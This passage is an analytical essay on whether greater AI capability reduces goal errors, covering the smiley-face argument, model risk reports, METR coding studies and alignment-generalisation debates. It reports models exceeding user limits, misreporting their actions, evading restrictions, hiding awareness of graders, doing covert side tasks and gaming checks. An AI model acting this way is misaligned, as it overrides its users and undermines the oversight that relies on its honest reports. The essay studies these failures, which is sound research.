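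OpenAI had a clearer setback in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits set by users. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

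The same model had become less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. If Jain is right, training that makes a model more persistent could reduce its technical failures but increase its goal errors. The two would then be causally linked, but in the opposite direction to the one the critics need.

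### Rarer errors and larger harms

Anthropic's risk rating rose between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 even though the audit scores improved. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low", and the Opus 5.5 card kept it there. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So the higher rating doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 made more goal errors than Opus 5.

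Risk ratings also reflect how much harm an error could do. The card for Opus 5 rates its risk as very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and highly capable model. Yet it also calls Opus 5 the most aligned model so far on the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the Opus and Mythos models, also rates its risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnets.

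Suppose an older model makes a goal error in one task out of 1,000, and the average error costs $10. A newer model makes a goal error in one task out of 10,000, but it has access to more important systems, so the average error costs $1,000. The expected cost per task rises from 1 cent to 10 cents, even though errors are ten times rarer.

Anthropic found a case of this kind when it tested Opus 5 with a safeguard that hands some conversations to the older Opus 4.8. The combination scored slightly worse on some measures of conduct because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic still considers it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is also less capable.

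The number of tasks matters as well. Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the Opus 5 outputs it monitored. At 0.01%, ten million outputs would contain 1,000 attempts. Most would probably do no harm, but a company that relies on a model for important work can't judge the risk from the percentage alone.

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the "low" rating thoroughly. Anthropic argues for it in the August report, with separate claims about how likely hidden misalignment is and how much harm known misalignment could do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

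### Why abler models might behave better

Even if goal errors were clearly becoming rarer, greater ability might not be the reason. Developers change their safety training from one model to the next, so a newer model is usually both more capable and differently trained. Suppose greater ability alone would raise the rate of goal errors from 6% to 9%, but better safety training cuts it to 3%. Someone comparing the two models would see the rate halve and might wrongly conclude that greater ability reduced it.

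Choosing which models to release creates a similar illusion. Suppose that ability and goal errors are unrelated among the 1,000 systems, so that 100 of the 500 competent ones have a goal error. If developers' tests catch 90 of these and the developers shelve them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, they will release 410 competent systems, including 10 with goal errors that the tests couldn't find. That is 2.4%, close to the 2% in the earlier table, even though ability had no effect on the systems' goals.

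This is an argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that testing can keep badly behaved systems out of use, but it doesn't support Pinker or Loosemore, who expect intelligence itself to prevent the fault.

Tests may also miss more errors in more capable models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was less likely than several other recent models to say it suspected it was being tested. But when Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found some cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader without mentioning it. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. So if tests find fewer errors in a more capable model, it may be making fewer errors, hiding them better, or both.

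Researchers could separate ability from safety training by giving models of several sizes the same training data and safety training, then comparing how often they make goal errors on tasks that each can do honestly. Pan and colleagues came close to this with simple agents, and Ren and colleagues tested base models, which at least removes the effect of chat training. Both studies include cases where more capable systems behaved worse.

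The cause may matter even to someone who only wants to predict the next model's behaviour, because ability and safety training may not keep improving together, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, much as the traffic agents went from letting cars join the motorway to stopping them on the slip road.

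## Does engineering get the correction that goals lack?

In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, training removed clumsy driving because it lowered the agents' scores, but kept the trick of stopping cars on the slip road because it raised them. Defenders of the smiley-face argument think this pattern is general. They argue that a machine can learn from its false beliefs about the world when its plans fail, but gets no such correction for a wrong goal because its plans still succeed.

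If this argument is right, a machine could keep improving as an engineer while its goal stayed just as wrong, and the smiley-face machine would need no special explanation. But the argument assumes that the world reliably corrects engineering mistakes and that nothing corrects mistaken goals, and neither assumption is entirely true.

### What a machine can learn from failure

Bensinger used this argument in 2013 to explain why he expected designers to achieve intelligence before kindness. He thought it was easy to let the world reward a reasoning machine for becoming smarter, but hard to arrange a similar reward for better answers to ethical dilemmas. He also doubted that a half-good machine would make itself more moral, because he thought that editing its own morality was at least as likely to leave it 40% good as 60% good.

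Suppose the machine that preferred to make 10<sup>15</sup> tiny pictures of smiles is 95% sure that its factory design works nine times in ten, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the design works only one time in ten. It builds three prototypes, and all of them fail. Its confidence in the design should drop from 95% to about 2.5%, so it has a strong reason to change the design. If the factory works, the machine counts 10<sup>15</sup> smiles, as it predicted. Nothing it observes can show that the pictures are worthless, because the value it gives them is not a prediction.

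Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he wrote. Training can fix a faulty way of forming beliefs because the faults lead to bad predictions, and there is essentially one right answer about what the world is like. But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and a machine could hold any of them consistently. He concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that once a machine can deal with situations very unlike its training, its abilities will keep working there but its good behaviour may not.

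*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, gives a more concrete example. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers involving logarithms almost always start with a 2. If it relies on this rule while modelling a suspension bridge in a storm, its results will be inconsistent, and it can track down the error. Now suppose a model has learned to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. It might notice both tendencies in itself, but whether it changes them depends on what it already values, and it could decide to drop the niceness.

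The essay also argues that sloppy training does less harm to abilities than to values. A model mistakenly trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records would still end up knowing more. But if the people rating a model's answers prefer agreeable ones to sincere ones, a sincere model will score lower, and training will make it less sincere. Something similar happened when OpenAI's labellers taught GPT-2 to write summaries by copying from the source text.

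The world does not always correct false beliefs. A machine can keep one indefinitely if it never acts on it, and the Goodfire essay accepts that a model must be able to think clearly enough to see what is going wrong. Goals can also be corrected, since designers can change a reward when they see it go wrong. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models are doing by reading records of their work, though they sometimes need another model's help with the longer ones.

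People can give goals some of the correction that the physical world doesn't. But someone has to recognise a bad goal before they can fix it, whereas a collapsing bridge reveals a fault whether or not anyone understands the design. A machine can make a bad goal harder to recognise by hiding it, but hiding a flaw in a bridge wouldn't stop the bridge from collapsing.

### The claim that alignment generalises further

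Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He had noticed a remark in a paper on training language models, which suggested that a reward model usually copes with new cases better than the model whose answers it judges. He gives five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about:

1. A reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model. Developers put relatively little effort into it, and it still works.
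2. A machine that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. There is no such simple rule for acting when it doesn't know how the world works.
3. Checking is generally easier than producing. For example, it takes much less work to verify a proof than to find one.
4. Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it. Very few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
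5. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they are any good at getting it.

Children are a poor example, because a child who knows she wants sweets has learned her own wishes, not her parents'. The smiley-face machine also has an accurate representation of its own goal.

The point about checking is better but needs a qualification. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike says that people aren't good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but can judge much more easily whether a possible bug is real once another model points it out. Checking may therefore be easy only when someone knows where to look. Checking a plan whose effects will take years to appear is harder still, because it requires good forecasts, and Millidge expects forecasting to be one of the abilities that lag behind.

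His rule about uncertainty is more promising. Suppose the machine assigns a 1% probability to tiny pictures counting as smiles. The picture plan still has an expected score of 9 × 10<sup>12</sup>, more than 9,000 times the score of the plan that makes people happy, so uncertainty doesn't help if the machine simply averages over the possibilities. Under Millidge's rule, it would treat the doubtful pictures as bad and choose the plan that makes people happy. But the rule works only if the machine detects its own uncertainty, which a machine with a learned classifier may not do. A machine this cautious would also reject many good but untried ideas.

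Millidge concedes that a more powerful model might find weaknesses in a reward model if it trained directly against it without constraints. He says that in current systems the model being trained usually is more powerful than the reward model. His concession is much the same as Soares's objection about faces.

OpenAI has since produced some evidence for Millidge's view. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared two versions of a model that had the same amount of training. For one version, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. That version did better on 44 of 53 tests of conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests,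 and its declines were significant on three.

Another version, trained only on conversations about health, also behaved better on tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the beneficial training reduced the damage to its behavior in other areas. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, since a small amount of good training improved behavior well beyond its own subject.

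These are a company's results on its own models, and some of the tests are internal. They also show good conduct carrying over to new subjects, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction is about a large increase in ability. Soares makes the same prediction in *A central AI alignment problem*, where he expects a "sharp left turn" in which AI systems start to work really well in areas far beyond their training and their alignment fails to keep up.

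No experiment on today's models can rule this out, but nobody has observed it in an AI. Yudkowsky relies heavily on human evolution, which he calls "our one data point". On current evidence, Millidge is right that models learn to judge outcomes fairly easily, and good conduct can spread further than the asymmetry argument implies. The argument is more convincing for machines whose work people can no longer check.

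### Designs that satisfy the wrong test

A design program may get no feedback from the real world while it works, although both sides tend to assume that the world corrects engineering mistakes. Its scores come from a test, a simulation or another model, and each of these is a proxy for whether the design works. If the scoring is faulty, the engineering goal is itself misspecified.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a famous experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits by keeping the best ones, varying them and testing them again. The researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some circuits scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby equipment instead of generating their own.

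The program tested real circuits, not simulated ones, and they produced the output the test required. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) points out that an "oscillator" that relies on a nearby source of noise may behave unpredictably elsewhere. A physical test corrects only the faults it covers, and inspecting the design may not reveal the others. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell found it hard to explain even the circuits that didn't rely on tricks. It also mentions evolved designs that matched other inventors' patents, so this kind of search can find real solutions as well as tricks.

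Drug-design programs have a similar problem when a scoring model guides their search. The model learns from laboratory data to predict a molecule's properties, and the program looks for molecules that score well. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) split a data set in two, then trained the scoring model on one half and a control model on the other. As the search continued, the molecules' scores from the first model rose, but their scores from the control model lagged behind and sometimes fell.

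Luck and selection can produce this gap even if the program has no strategy for fooling the scoring model. Suppose 1,000 molecules all have a true value of 0.5, and the scoring model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top molecule will score about 0.82, but an independent control model will score it at about 0.5. If the program searches a million molecules, the top score rises to about 0.99, but that molecule's true value is still 0.5.

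*Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021) attributes the failures to the scoring models, not the search programs. Its journal version, *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment on three sets of data with three search programs, running each program ten times. Attributing the failures to the scoring models is a reasonable defence of the search programs, but it also means that the fault lies in the proxy, as in the smiley-face story. Designers can improve a faulty scoring model, but to discover the fault they need data that the program hasn't already used.

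METR found a comparable gap in software. For its *Research Update* (2025), it tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions and judged none fit to use without further work.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample is very small. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the whole job. The work still passed because the tests left out much of what the projects needed. The agent couldn't see the tests, so it wasn't gaming them as the models in *ImpossibleBench* did.

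In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of it. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to code that didn't solve the problem.

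METR doesn't claim that the models can't do better work. They had only one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models might do better. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. Programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works.

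Even a maintainer's approval is only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to make software faster, records whether projects accept the agents' changes. In a pilot, it also compares the improvement an agent claims with the improvement the researchers measure. A claim passes if the measured improvement is at least half as large, so an agent that claims 40% has to deliver at least 20%.

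These cases support the critics when a machine's goal is to pass a test, because a bridge that collapses after the machine has received its score doesn't affect that goal. The smiley-face machine needs working factories, so it would have a reason to find out why a promising prototype had led to fewer smileys. Developers train today's models partly with automatic checks, so the critics' point applies more to those models than to the machine in the story.

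### The arithmetic of long projects

Even a machine whose goal is a working design may fail if a project has enough steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody can repair a mistake, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. A 100-step project then succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

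Checking the work can help as much as making each step ten times more reliable. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a check catches nine failures in ten and allows one retry. A step can then succeed at the first attempt, or it can fail, be caught by the check and succeed on the retry:

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891

Over 100 steps, this again gives about a 90% chance of success.

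| Reliability of each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, no check | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99%, with a check and one retry | 90% | 34% |
| 99.9%, no check | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9%, with a check and one retry | 99% | 90% |

So a machine that makes a fair number of mistakes could still finish a long project if it can detect most of them. This weakens the argument of critics who infer from a machine's occasional blunders that it could never build anything complicated.

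The calculation assumes that a retry has a fresh chance of success and that the check keeps working. If the machine always repeats its mistake, retrying doesn't help, and the chance of completing all 100 steps stays at 37%. If the machine learned to fool the check on half the mistakes it would otherwise have caught, the chance of success would fall from 90% to about 57%. Gaming the checks can therefore ruin a long project even if each step is quite reliable.

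Retries don't fix a wrong goal. A smiley-face machine that checks its work by counting smileys will approve every factory that makes them.

METR's time horizons depend heavily on the reliability required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, meaning it could complete tasks of that length about half the time. Its 80% time horizon was only about 15 minutes.

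The odds of success were 1 to 1 on an hour-long task and 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task. If the odds kept rising in proportion as tasks got shorter, 99% reliability, or odds of 99 to 1, would require tasks of about 36 seconds. By the same rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would imply a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. Both figures are rough extrapolations, and METR didn't consider even the 11.3 hours robust. But they show why a model that can sometimes complete a day's work may not be reliable enough to run a factory.

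Time horizons also rely on scoring that may miss faults. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks that took people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, which was close to what its time horizon would suggest. If METR had counted only code that was ready to use, the model would have looked much less capable. But a developer can divide a long project into short tasks and check each one, so a short horizon at high reliability doesn't rule out a long project.

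### Designing nanotechnology with few experiments

The smiley-face machine would need to build nanotechnology before it could check how well a full-size factory worked. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine could do this. In MIRI's list, he cites detailed analysis of what nanotechnology could physically do and argues that even the lower limits are high enough to make it dangerous. He says critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

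Scientists have also disagreed about whether such machines are possible. In a debate published in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical assembler couldn't control chemical reactions precisely just by moving molecules into place. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular assemblers, pointed to the molecular machinery in living cells. Even if Drexler was right, such a machine might take many years of experiments to design.

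Yudkowsky's own argument makes those experiments important. He says nobody could let a machine fail a million times at building nanotechnology as part of its training, so the machine would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere. But if machines become good engineers because the world corrects their mistakes, they will get the least correction in a field where they can make few attempts.

He could reply that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a machine that had learned them from other problems wouldn't need to start again. That is plausible for general principles but less convincing for the details of a new design, because the machine would have to rely on simulations. A powerful search could find designs that exploit errors in the simulation, as the drug-design programs found molecules that their scoring models overrated. A very capable machine might know where its simulations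 were unreliable and avoid those designs, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

Designed proteins are a more practical test because researchers can make them and see whether they work. In 2023, Watson and colleagues reported that about 19% of the proteins they designed to attach to chosen targets did so in the laboratory. They estimated that this was roughly 100 times the success rate of an earlier method. In 2025, Pacesa and colleagues reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target.

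A success rate of 19% is very useful if researchers can test many designs. If each design has an independent 19% chance of working, there is about a 98.5% chance that at least one of 20 will work. But suppose engineers had to build a machine from ten different parts, each with the same independent chance of working, without testing any of them. The chance that all ten would work is about one in 16 million. Even if each part had a 90% chance, the whole machine would work only about 35% of the time.

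Better predictions have greatly reduced the number of experiments that protein designers need, which partly supports Yudkowsky. But the laboratory results don't show that a machine could do without experiments. They also don't provide a success rate for the kind of nanotechnology in his story, because proteins that attach to a target are much simpler than a factory that builds copies of itself.

### What the biology results measure

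Biology has the same gap between a good answer on a screen and work that succeeds in a laboratory. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory tasks. On the main measure, four participants with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of those who could use only the internet (6.6%).

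The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped people finish the work. But so few people finished in either group that the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit. The models were from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to current ones.

Anthropic has reported more concern about well-resourced people. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 says that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help those who wanted to cause harm. Anthropic nevertheless judged that its model hadn't crossed the company's own threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

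The trial and the threshold finding are about how much a model can help people, not what it can design by itself. People who work with a model can notice failures, ask for another suggestion and fix mistakes themselves. Experts can often do this, though beginners may not be able to. The smiley-face machine would have to do all of it without help from people who shared its goal.

A model can be dangerous without misunderstanding human goals if it follows a malicious person's instructions, so evidence of that danger doesn't show that a model with a foolish goal could carry out a project alone. A beginner's failure in the laboratory with a model's help doesn't show that the model couldn't do it, since the model may have given good advice that the beginner couldn't follow. To test independent design, researchers would have to give a model a harmless project, let it plan and revise the work without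 expert help, and count how often the finished result worked.
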